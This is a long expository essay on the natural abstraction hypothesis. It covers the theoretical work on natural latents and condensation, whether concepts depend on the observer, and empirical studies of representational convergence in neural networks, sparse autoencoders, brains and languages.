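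For any set of questions, the amount of information that must be read to answer them can't be lower than the entropy of the answers taken together. A condensation is perfect if it achieves this minimum for every set. Eisenstat proved that any two systems of notebooks that are close enough to perfect approximately correspond. Kirchner explains that the match is cumulative. The two systems may divide information differently between general and specific notebooks, but for any set of tags, the notebooks with at least those tags contain about the same information in both systems.

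Demski reports that Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain what different minds have in common without assuming this. Demski notes that the mathematics doesn't reflect that aim, since whenever its conditions hold there is a correct set of latent variables, apart from differences in labelling. But Demski also prefers to treat the given variables as questions of interest rather than raw observations. On that reading, two people must care about the same questions before the theorem applies to their concepts.

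Perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. For example, suppose two bits are independent and fair, and a third records whether they differ. Any two of the bits determine the third, so together the three contain two bits of information. But no two of them share any information, so there is nothing to put in a common notebook, and storing them separately takes three bits. Demski also objects that the theory ignores computation, so a clerk may need any amount of work to turn the notebooks into answers, and that the rules for fetching notebooks seem artificial, though the results depend on them.

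The theory describes a good arrangement without giving a method for finding one. Kirchner got the scoring to work on small examples and on a small language model, but did not test whether two systems that score well agree, which is the claim that matters for shared concepts. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asks for examples that are "a bit less artificial" than the existing ones, which involve things like sums of biased dice rolls.

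Eisenstat also considers cases of partial agreement, which bear on Wentworth's claim that the space of natural abstractions is roughly discrete. One is a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by a random step at each moment. A learner might describe it by dividing the time into two intervals, then dividing each of those, and so on, using the position at each dividing point as a latent variable. Another learner might do the same with different dividing points. Both descriptions capture the structure of the walk, but Eisenstat does not expect their variables to match one to one. Instead, a few of one learner's variables would together approximately determine each of the other's. If the walk lasted a day, a learner that never divided it at noon would have no concept of "the position at noon", but could estimate it fairly well from the positions it tracked on either side.

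## Checking how far the proof depends on the observer

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two observables. If that division came from Alice's and Bob's eyes or habits, a shared concept might show only that they were alike.

### Dividing the world into parts

Suppose two equal particles are either both about 10 centimetres to the left of a mark or both about 10 centimetres to the right, with equal probability. Around that point, each particle's position varies by a centimetre or so, independently of the other's and following the same bell curve. If X₁ and X₂ are the two positions, the side is very nearly a perfect natural latent, because either position reveals the side and the positions are independent given the side.

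A physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and its separation (one position minus the other), which together determine both positions. But the separation carries no information about the side, and because the variations follow bell curves of equal width, it is also independent of the centre of mass. A constant then mediates between the two, so by Theorem 1 every redundant variable must be constant too. The side is therefore a natural latent only in the original description. Cruder changes to the description can have similar effects. For example, listing an observable twice makes everything in it redundant.

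Wentworth answers that physics supplies the division. Influences travel through neighbouring regions of space and time, so a learner senses the world in local patches, and no animal receives a signal that mixes the states of five distant patches. Learners may still describe the inside of each patch differently, but any reversible re-description of X₁ alone leaves mediation and redundancy unchanged. Physicists who try to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction face a similar choice of variables, and several also appeal to locality.

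Locality rules out bizarre mixtures, but a centre of mass is an ordinary one that physicists use for the Earth and the Moon, and for the atoms in a molecule. Critics add that a series of local changes, each involving a few neighbouring patches, can add up to one that mixes many distant patches, so it is hard to say which descriptions locality rules out. Wentworth's reply does establish that observers who divide the world by location will find the same natural latents over those locations. Creatures with bodies have to start from what is happening in particular places, so this group may include every observer anyone is likely to meet.

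Locality also doesn't determine how large the patches should be. Wentworth and Lorell split their die rolls into two batches because their error bound grows with the number of observables, so treating each roll as a separate observable gives a poor guarantee. In a gas, any chunk with enough molecules works.

Everyday objects are harder. A critic who reviewed Wentworth's work gave the example of windows. An observer can infer a good deal about an unseen window, such as its likely width and tint, from the other windows in the building, and perhaps "window" summarises this shared information. But the observer first has to pick out the other windows, which seems to require the concept that the procedure should produce. A learner might avoid this circularity by starting with arbitrary patches and regrouping them as patterns appear, but the 2025 theorems don't describe such a process.

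The same reviewer complained that one of Wentworth's earlier theorems held only for infinitely many variables, while there are only finitely many windows. The 2025 theorems avoid this problem because they need only two observables. But if an abstraction is whatever still matters "far away", somebody still has to decide how far. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing a few feet away but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy.

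### What an observer can measure

Another critic challenged Wentworth by arguing that pressure is a useful summary of a gas because people care about things roughly their own size. Someone who cared only about the exact position of one molecule would seem to have no use for it.

Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still be the right summary. The molecule's later position is part of the later state of the gas, and collisions destroy everything else that an observer with ordinary instruments could have known about the earlier state. The critic objected that knowing the pressure doesn't help locate a particular molecule. Both are right, because the three quantities together contain all the usable information, but most of it doesn't help answer this question. The container's shape limits where the molecule can be, and knowing the pressure doesn't narrow that down further.

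Wentworth then argued that observers can't choose which facts to track. Their instruments determine which states of the gas they can tell apart, and they can choose only what else to throw away. The critic concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that an observer with different senses could have different summaries, so natural abstractions depend on the observer and possibly on the observer's goals.

Observers with different instruments can still arrive at the same summary, though. Wentworth's argument about superintelligences suggests that observers with very different abilities would summarize a gas by the same few conserved quantities. In classical physics, only someone with near-perfect knowledge of the starting state, and the computing power to use it, could make better predictions.

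Critics have also questioned whether the gas example is as objective as it looks. Entropy depends on how many detailed arrangements of the molecules look the same at large scale. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists can count arrangements only after dividing the possibilities into cells, a step called coarse-graining. Classical mechanics does not determine how large the cells should be. Temperature also has no single microscopic basis, since the light inside a hot oven has a temperature but contains no molecules. On this view, the variables that Wentworth treats as features of the gas partly reflect physicists' choices.

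The size of the cells matters less than this suggests, because halving every cell adds the same constant to the entropy of every state of a given quantity of gas and leaves the differences between states unchanged. But a physicist could group the arrangements in a way unrelated to energy or volume, and Wentworth needs a reason to reject that grouping.

*What Is a Macrostate?*, by Shalizi and Moore, describes an observer who chooses what to measure and then takes measurements over time. Each record of past measurements implies probabilities for future ones, and the observer puts two records in the same class if they imply the same probabilities. These classes predict future measurements as well as the complete records do. They are the coarsest classes that do so, and they are unique except in cases with zero probability.

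The procedure can show that a variable is missing. Someone who records the position of a steadily moving particle can't predict its next position from the latest one alone, but can from the latest two, which amounts to discovering velocity. The procedure can also show that a distinction is useless. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals are the same at both ends, so an observer who recorded which end pointed up would get random results and could drop the distinction without losing predictive power.

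The observer chooses the measurements, and the behaviour of the system determines the best summary of them. An arbitrary grouping of molecular arrangements usually fails because it doesn't contain enough information to predict even its own future. This is a good reply to the charge that any grouping will do, but it still leaves the observer a lot to choose. Thermodynamics describes a fluid by its totals, and hydrodynamics describes it by the density at each place. Shalizi and Moore consider both correct and neither more objective, because "Nature has no preferred questions". The observer also chooses how often to measure. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas only once a year, each reading is useless for predicting the next, so the best summary contains no information.

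Shalizi and Moore also admit they can't explain why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, while other variables are useful only for particular materials. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs an explanation of this, because it holds that the same summaries serve many different purposes.

### What an observer wants

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a forum post, argues that when two systems share an abstraction, this is almost entirely because the systems are similar. The post imagines a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor around and can flip the colour of the square under it. One player scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. If its program has to be short, it will do better with a rule about "top half" and "bottom half" than with separate instructions for all 36 squares. A second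 player scores for white squares around the edge and black ones in the middle, so it needs "edge" and "middle" instead.

The two players see the same board in the same way and have the same limits, but form different concepts because their goals differ. The post argues that if the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

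The game is a poor model of the world in one respect, because its board starts in a random configuration and the real world has far more structure. If each square's colour is independent of the others, the only natural latent over the squares is a constant. The theorems then give no reason to expect a shared concept, and only the players' goals are left to shape their concepts. A commenter on the post suggested putting both players on one board. Each would then need the other's concepts to predict the board's next state.

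In reply to the post, Wentworth accepts that systems must share most of their environment but denies that they need similar goals or limits. Wentworth says that if systems with different goals failed to converge, this would be a clear sign that the hypothesis was false, provided that the goals reward general-purpose ability and the systems acquire it. A system with that ability could in principle avoid natural abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. Less capable systems will use only some of the natural abstractions, and they are more likely to use the same ones if their senses and goals are similar.

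Wentworth expects general ability to have this effect because of uncertainty about goals. In some games, players don't find out how to win until late, so until then they do best to gather resources, information and tools that would help with almost any objective. A mind that develops under such conditions should learn many abstractions and be able to pick up more when it needs them. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they built cameras that detect it and now use the concept routinely. Wentworth expects that if an AI system developed a goal involving some obscure molecular pattern, people could learn that concept too once they paid attention to it.

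This weaker kind of convergence allows different minds to use different concepts, provided that sufficiently general minds can learn each other's. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of honeybees, whose dances tell other bees where to find nectar. People can understand the dances, but only because researchers wanted to and spent years studying them. The reviewer who discussed windows argued that any definition of "natural abstraction" loose enough to include windows will include a great many other things, and that which of them a mind attends to will depend on its design, training and objectives.

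A mind's goals matter most when it can't store everything useful. The best summary that loses nothing is the same whatever its user values, but when a summary has to leave something out, what it should keep depends on the user's goals. If a weather forecast could answer only one yes-or-no question, a farmer would want to know whether it will rain, a sailor whether it will be windy, and a cyclist whether it will be both dry and calm.

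Wentworth answers that people can refer to a summary without having it in their heads. Long before anyone could read DNA, people could tell that something made trees of the same species alike, and they could talk and reason about it. This helps explain how two people can mean the same thing by the name of a species. But being able to refer to a summary doesn't help a mind that has to make predictions from the part of it that it can store, and minds with different values may store different parts.

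### Whether concepts are separate

The cyclist's question combines rain and wind, and such combinations are a problem for the claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A gear has a rotation speed ω and a temperature T. An observer can measure both from any patch of the gear, and can therefore calculate any combination of them, such as ωT or ω²/T. These combinations form a continuous family, so natural abstractions can be discrete only if learners settle on speed and temperature and ignore nearly all the combinations.

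The theorems don't show that they will. The natural latent over two patches of the gear has to account for everything the patches share, so it includes both ω and T. But for a gear turning in one direction, the pair ωT and ω/T contains the same information as the pair ω and T, so both pairs satisfy the mediation and redundancy conditions equally well.

The gear's surroundings give a better reason to prefer speed and temperature. The motion of the next gear depends on ω and hardly at all on T, while the warmth of the nearby air depends mainly on T. A learner that considers the gear together with each of its neighbours would have a reason to keep the two quantities separate. This works less well in machines where friction makes fast gears hot.

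Wentworth's main evidence for discreteness is how quickly children learn words. Fast learning does require strong expectations about what a word could mean, but the possible meanings could still form a continuous range if nobody needs to be exact. A child who hears "tall" used of three adults and "short" of three toddlers could draw the line almost anywhere in between and get by for years, because ordinary conversation seldom depends on exactly where the line is.

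Experiments suggest that people's concepts often differ without anyone noticing. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people and asked half of them about animals and half about American politicians. A typical question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each participant answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, each of them twice. They gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing. But agreement between different people averaged only 50%.

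Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model that sorts people with similar answers into groups and favors fewer groups. With up to 100 people per concept, they found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept. They estimate that the population has at least ten to thirty versions of even common nouns. Participants also tended to overestimate how many others would agree with them.

These results are less damaging to Wentworth than they look. Two people can disagree about whether finches are more like whales or penguins and still agree about which birds are finches. The model also sorts people into groups by design, so its results can't show whether concepts vary discretely or smoothly. The study does weaken the inference from successful conversation to shared concepts, since participants assumed an agreement that often didn't exist. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can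 coordinate without conceptual agreement. The evidence for discreteness is therefore best for typical examples, where slightly different concepts would give the same answers anyway.

### When translation is possible but too hard

Two learners can have the same information and still be unable to translate between their concepts. Cryptographers study one-way permutations, which are rules for scrambling data that are reversible in principle and easy to apply, but infeasible to undo. Suppose Alice has a natural latent Λ, and Bob stores only f(Λ), where f is a one-way permutation. Bob's version is also a natural latent, because either observable determines it and it contains all the information in Λ. Each latent determines the other with zero bits of uncertainty. But entropy doesn't measure how much computation a translation needs, and nobody could work out Λ from f(Λ) in a reasonable time.

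Bob might be able to go back to X₁ and work out Λ directly if he knew what to look for, but an engineer with access only to Bob's internal state could not. This matters because one purpose of the theory is to help people find familiar concepts inside AI systems. Wentworth and Lorell are careful to promise only "translatability in principle".

A learner has little reason to scramble its own concepts so thoroughly, since it has to use them, and a scrambled temperature doesn't help it decide whether to touch a stove. Such extreme scrambling is therefore unlikely unless someone does it deliberately, but there are many levels of difficulty between a code anyone can read and one nobody can. Researchers have developed versions of information theory that count only the information that can be extracted with limited computing power. If natural latents were redefined in those terms, what counted as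 a natural latent would depend on the observer's computing power as well as their senses. The theory would also need an account of which concepts a learner can find with a realistic amount of data.

### From an observer to a society

A concept can depend on the observer without depending on a society. A creature that lived alone would still have senses, goals and a limited memory, and its concepts would depend on all of them. In an example from *Abstractions are not Natural*, a system that sees through a black-and-white camera may never form the concept "blue", while one with a colour camera does, and this difference doesn't involve a community or its customs.

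Units of length, by contrast, do depend on a community's customs. As a commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* observed, people in different cultures have used yards, cubits and stadia, and would probably choose other units if history ran again. But all of these units measure distance, and while the concept of distance may depend on being a creature that moves through space, it doesn't seem to depend on which community that creature belongs to.

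Something can also depend on a society without depending much on the observer, such as which side of the road people drive on. So someone who thinks objects such as money or landlords are socially constructed doesn't need to claim that they depend on the observer at all.

A constructionist about ideas needs classifications to depend partly on the observer. If the world forced every capable observer to classify things the same way, nobody could reasonably claim that people might have classified them differently. The constructionist must also show that people with the same senses and needs had at least two workable classifications available, and that institutions or customs influenced which one they adopted. Showing that a bat or an alien would use another classification doesn't establish this.

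Shalizi and Moore's account is compatible with social influence on categories, because it begins with a choice of what to measure, and people often learn this from others. Medical students, for example, learn which signs of illness to record. If their teachers had taught them to record different signs, the categories that best predicted their records might have been different, even with the same patients. The patients' bodies would still determine which categories predicted those records well.

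## Measuring whether real learners arrive at the same concepts

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems concern two finished models and do not show what learning produces. Researchers can check this in neural networks by training many of them separately and examining their internal workings. Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained networks to arrange the same inputs in similar ways internally. If it is widespread, that is some evidence that learners of the same world come to use similar summaries.

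### Comparing two networks

Each layer of a network turns an input into a long list of numbers. Researchers treat the list as the coordinates of a point, so a thousand photographs become a thousand points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They can then compare two networks by checking which inputs lie close together in each. Comparing the coordinates directly would be useless, because the first number in one network doesn't correspond to the first number in another.

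One common measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input, it takes the k closest other inputs in each network and finds what fraction of them the two networks have in common. The score is the average of these fractions. As an invented example, suppose two networks each place five pictures along a line:

| | cat | tiger | dog | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
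| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the tiger in network A and the dog in network B. The nearest neighbours of the tiger and the dog also differ between the networks, but the car and the bus are nearest to each other in both. The score is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. With k = 2, each animal's two neighbours are the other two animals in both networks. For the car and the bus, one of the two neighbours matches, so the score rises to 0.8. Both networks separate animals from vehicles but arrange the animals differently, and the choice of k determines which of these facts dominates the score.

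Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all the pairs at once. For each network, one makes a table of how similar every input is to every other, then shifts the table so that each row and column averages zero. CKA measures how nearly proportional the two tables are:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ · ‖K_B‖)

Here K_A and K_B are the shifted tables, and the numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries. ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Proportional tables score 1. The two networks above score about 0.93, because the large gap between animals and vehicles outweighs the small differences among the animals.

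These scores can be low even when two networks share a natural latent, because one of them may store it in a scrambled form. A high score is evidence that the networks also lay out their information in similar ways, which the theorems don't guarantee.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph and a caption are like two shadows of the same scene, and a network that models either one well enough should also model the scene.

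Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks arranged images similarly, while the weaker ones varied more. They then gave vision models images from Wikipedia and gave language models only the captions. The two kinds of model still had nearest neighbours that overlapped more than expected by chance. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

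They also gave reasons to expect convergence. Fewer arrangements work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks should differ less. Larger networks can also represent more solutions, which makes them more likely to include the best one, if there is one. The argument from many tasks resembles Wentworth's argument that minds with uncertain goals will learn general-purpose abstractions. But more than one solution could remain, since a network could do every task equally well by representing a gear's speed and temperature or by representing their product and ratio.

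Huh and colleagues also recognised that learners with different senses may share too little information to converge completely. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

### Correcting for the size of the networks

Larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two. The first is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. The similarity score CKA is above zero even for unrelated networks, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. The second is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. That score is more likely to be high by chance when there are more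 layers to compare. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and find a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

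(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images, as Huh and colleagues had. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

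The correction can turn a rise in the CKA score into a fall. Suppose a small model scores 0.5 against a threshold of 0.4, and a large one scores 0.6 against a threshold of 0.55. The corrected scores are about 0.17 and 0.11. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this can happen in practice. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. In some model families, the threshold grows faster with model size than the CKA score does.

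The trend in scores with model size was measured in four families of language models. A trend of 1 means that scores rose with every increase in size, and −1 means that they fell with every increase.

| Model family | CKA trend before correction | CKA trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

It would be odd if LLaMA models really became less similar to vision models as they improved while Pythia models became more similar. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the corrected trend had the same sign as the uncorrected one in all four families. The correction also barely changed the results from a version of CKA designed to have a chance score of zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement remains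 an open question.

Shi and colleagues' evidence is limited in places, since the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends cover only three model sizes each. They also found a weakness in the result that both sides accept. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step and compared the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trend in the nearest-neighbour score went from 0.84 to −0.92. It is therefore fairly certain that vision and language models agree more than chance would predict, but less certain that their agreement increases as they get better.

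### How fine the agreement goes

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Aristotelian comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. It then counts the links that two networks' trees share.

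By this measure, all 204 pairs of vision and language models agreed more than chance would predict, and agreement generally rose with capability. You and colleagues then also required the shared links to have similar lengths. Under their mildest requirement, which reduces a link's weight by about 9% if its length differs by 10% between the networks, the tree score kept 83% of its value. Under a stricter requirement, which reduces the same link's weight by about 61%, it kept 35%. The nearest-neighbour score fell almost as much. They conclude that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

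The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the tree score mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. In the example of the five pictures, three of the four links in each network's tree join a picture to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues prove that a spanning tree always contains every such link, and find that these links make up about 88% of those that vision and language models share. The finding about distances doesn't have this problem, but it matters less for shared concepts, because two people can both think of wolves as close to dogs without agreeing on how close.

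*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raised a more serious challenge. In a set of 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some are only loosely related to it because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of images, a vision model might match a photo of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car, so the two models find different neighbours even though both matches are good.

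Koepke and colleagues compared one vision model with one language model on increasingly large sets of image-caption pairs. When the score used each item's ten nearest neighbours, it fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When the score used the nearest 1% of the set instead, agreement between vision and language stayed about the same as the set grew.

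Shi and colleagues answer that ten neighbours among 15 million are a much finer test than ten among 1,024, so at least part of the fall comes from the change of scale. They saw a similar fall in their own experiment, from 0.091 to 0.0085, as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images. The two accounts are compatible, since both imply that vision and language models agree about broad groupings and disagree about the details. Koepke and colleagues' further tests support this. They wrote longer and longer captions for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into categories, in case the short captions had left out the details. Agreement stopped improving once the captions reached 100 to 250 words, and was still well below the agreement between two vision models.

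They also tested Huh and colleagues' prediction that language models would keep becoming more like vision models as they improved. When they measured improvement with tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models did not continue the earlier trend. The trend partly continued on two older measures that are closer to plain text prediction.

This pattern fits a modest form of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Learners with very different inputs seem to separate cars from dogs in similar ways, which is the kind of agreement Wentworth's argument about clumps of points predicts. The evidence that they would agree about borderline cases is much weaker, because they agree least about things that are similar.

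### Untrained networks and brains

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and found that the models were less alike after training than before it. If convergence comes from learning about the world, training should have made them more alike. Their average CKA was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training, and the nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.592 to 0.435.

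The CKA figures aren't corrected for width, which could explain why they are so high. But width hardly affects the nearest-neighbour score, which would be below 0.01 by chance alone. More likely, the scores are high because the models share a basic design and receive the same text. A random network will give similar outputs for texts that look alike on the surface, and another random network of similar design may do the same. Training could then replace this superficial similarity between networks with a smaller similarity based on meaning. So the result shows that a high score between language models doesn't prove they have learned the same thing. It doesn't show that training fails to produce shared concepts. The objection is weaker for comparisons of images with captions, because the two networks receive different inputs.

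Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If models were alike because they had found the truth, one would expect them to be more alike on the problems they got right. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They proposed this after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

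Language models can also be compared with human brains, which have a very different design. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used brain scans of people reading, listening or watching. Most fit a linear rule that predicts brain activity from a model's internal activity, then test the rule's accuracy. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. However, when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Another found that a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, already predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues think the overall evidence supports convergence, though they accept that neither size nor skill at predicting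 words fully explains it.

### Looking for single concepts

A score that compares whole networks doesn't show whether they share a particular concept such as "dog". Some researchers have looked for individual neurons that respond to the same thing in different networks. Huh and colleagues describe work on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual pattern in a range of vision models. But a network often spreads a concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts, so matching neurons one by one misses many shared concepts.

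A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a larger network's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many of the features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a type of phrase. If a language model has a definite set of concepts, we might hope this method would find the same set each time.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only their random starting weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in each version. They saw the same problem in three language models and with several kinds of sparse autoencoder. They recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the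 model's activity rather than a complete list of the features it really uses.

The 30% figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear across runs provide most of what is needed to rebuild the activity and predict text. The unstable features contribute little individually, and most of them respond to rare details of wording. In an artificial example where the researchers knew the right answer, separate runs found the same small group of dimensions but divided it into different features. The gear's speed and temperature have the same ambiguity. So some features seem to be stable, which supports Wentworth's claim that concepts are roughly discrete, while the divisions between the others seem partly arbitrary.

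These two studies compare different descriptions of one model. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, used sparse autoencoders to compare separate models, including vision models with language models. The sets of features assigned to each input often matched better across models than the original arrangement of points did. The researchers propose that different models learn the same facts about which objects have which attributes, but give the attributes different weights and directions.

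Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single point, agree more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is also how the error in an average shrinks as a sample grows. This suggests that some disagreements between models are errors that more data would remove. A lack of data can't explain all of them, since Koepke and colleagues found that vision models agree with one another about fine details, and so do language models, but the two groups disagree with each other.

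Translation is another way to test for shared concepts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method for converting one text-embedding model's points into another's without matching pairs. It sends the points from both models through a shared intermediate space. The method is trained so that the translated points are indistinguishable from the second model's own, and translating them back recovers the originals. This can work only if the two sets of points have similar shapes, because shape is the only information the method can use to match them. Koepke and colleagues caution that work of this type has succeeded only in restricted settings and doesn't extend to realistic collections of images and text.

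### The world, or people's descriptions of it

Nearly all the networks in these studies learned from material that people made. Language models learn from human writing. Some vision models learn from pictures with human labels, and others, such as CLIP, learn from pictures with captions. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models match language models better than other vision models do, as one would expect if models learn human ways of sorting things from captions. Even a vision model that uses no labels or captions learns from photographs, and people chose what to photograph and how to frame it. People also chose the Wikipedia images in the test data and wrote their captions.

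Networks may therefore agree about dogs and cars for either of two reasons. Dogs and cars may form compact clusters in the world, which any good learner would find. Or the people who took the photographs and wrote the text may sort things into dogs and cars, so that a network trained on either learns their categories. Most of the results above fit both explanations. Even a rise in agreement as networks become more capable fits both, because a better model of human data should reproduce human categories more faithfully.

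Shared data almost certainly account for some of the agreement. Koepke and colleagues remark that overlapping internet data would be expected to produce broad agreement about categories. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues as evidence that overlap in data and tasks makes networks more similar. No one knows how much agreement would remain without any overlap. Brain scans can't settle this, because the people scanned grew up among the same words and objects that the models learned from.

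*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) shows that the difficulty is partly philosophical. Suppose part of a brain becomes active whenever its owner sees a dog, and sometimes when the owner sees a horse in bad light. The activity could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, with no mistakes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and correlations alone can't solve it. In the same way, a network's "dog" feature might represent dogs or the things people call dogs. An alignment score can't distinguish these, because it will be high if two networks represent the same thing, whichever it is. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses the feature, and at what counts as success or failure when it does.

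The two explanations partly overlap. People are learners too, so if "dog" is a natural abstraction, that is presumably why they have a word for it. A network that copies people's categories would then learn the natural one. The explanations make different predictions only about learners that have no access to people's choices.

An experiment could test those predictions by removing people's choices about what to record while keeping the world the same. Researchers could train one group of networks only on recordings from cameras placed at random in streets, fields and houses and set to record on a fixed schedule. A second group would learn from photographs that people took in the same places, and a third from what residents wrote about them. Each group should include several designs and training methods, since networks might otherwise agree because they were built or trained alike. Comparing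 untrained networks would show how much agreement to expect without learning, and comparing networks trained on the same data would show how much is achievable.

If "dog" is a natural abstraction, the networks trained on recordings should develop a feature that picks out dogs, and they should agree with the photograph and text groups about as well as those groups agree with each other. If the category comes from people, the photograph and text groups should still agree with each other, but the recording group should agree with them little more than untrained networks do. The researchers should include unusual cases, such as wolves, toy dogs and statues of dogs, to see which of them each network groups with dogs.

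This would remove people's choices about what to record, but the recordings would still show people, so a network trained on enough recordings of a market might learn to pick out money. Researchers would therefore also need to vary people's conventions. They could have two groups of writers describe the same recordings, where one group might use a single word for cups and bowls while the other sorts vessels by material. Networks trained on the descriptions would probably follow their writers' conventions. The informative result would be whether networks trained only on the recordings favoured one of the two conventions or neither.

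None of the studies described above has this design. Some researchers are moving towards learners that rely less on text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) looks for convergence among networks that predict how an action will change a scene, a setting it describes as largely unexplored. The section after next discusses other relevant experiments, which test whether networks can learn about objects from video alone.

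Both explanations give some reason to expect familiar concepts in a system that keeps learning from human text and images. They have different implications for a system that learns mainly from its own experience. If present agreement comes mostly from shared human data, there is little reason to expect such a system to arrive at human categories.

### Word meanings and colours across languages

Human groups provide another test, because people everywhere have similar brains and live in the same physical world but grow up in different cultures. *Cultural Influences on Word Meanings Revealed Through Large-Scale Semantic Alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. The study used patterns of word use in text to find the words closest to each meaning in each language, then measured how well these neighbourhoods matched across languages. This method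 resembles the nearest-neighbour comparison of networks.

Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched much better across languages than words for natural kinds (such as animals and plants), common actions and artefacts. If words named natural divisions that everyone perceives, the words for natural kinds should have matched especially well. Languages matched better if they were historically related, or if their speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures.

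This counts against the view that "tree" is a safer candidate for a natural abstraction than "aunt", but less than it first appears to, because a word's neighbours depend on what people say about a thing as well as on what the word refers to. Speakers of two languages could apply their words for "goat" to exactly the same animals, even if one group talks about goats mainly as food and the other mainly as wealth. The comparison favours number words, because their neighbours are mostly other number words in every language. The study is good evidence that associations vary with culture, but weaker evidence that category boundaries do.

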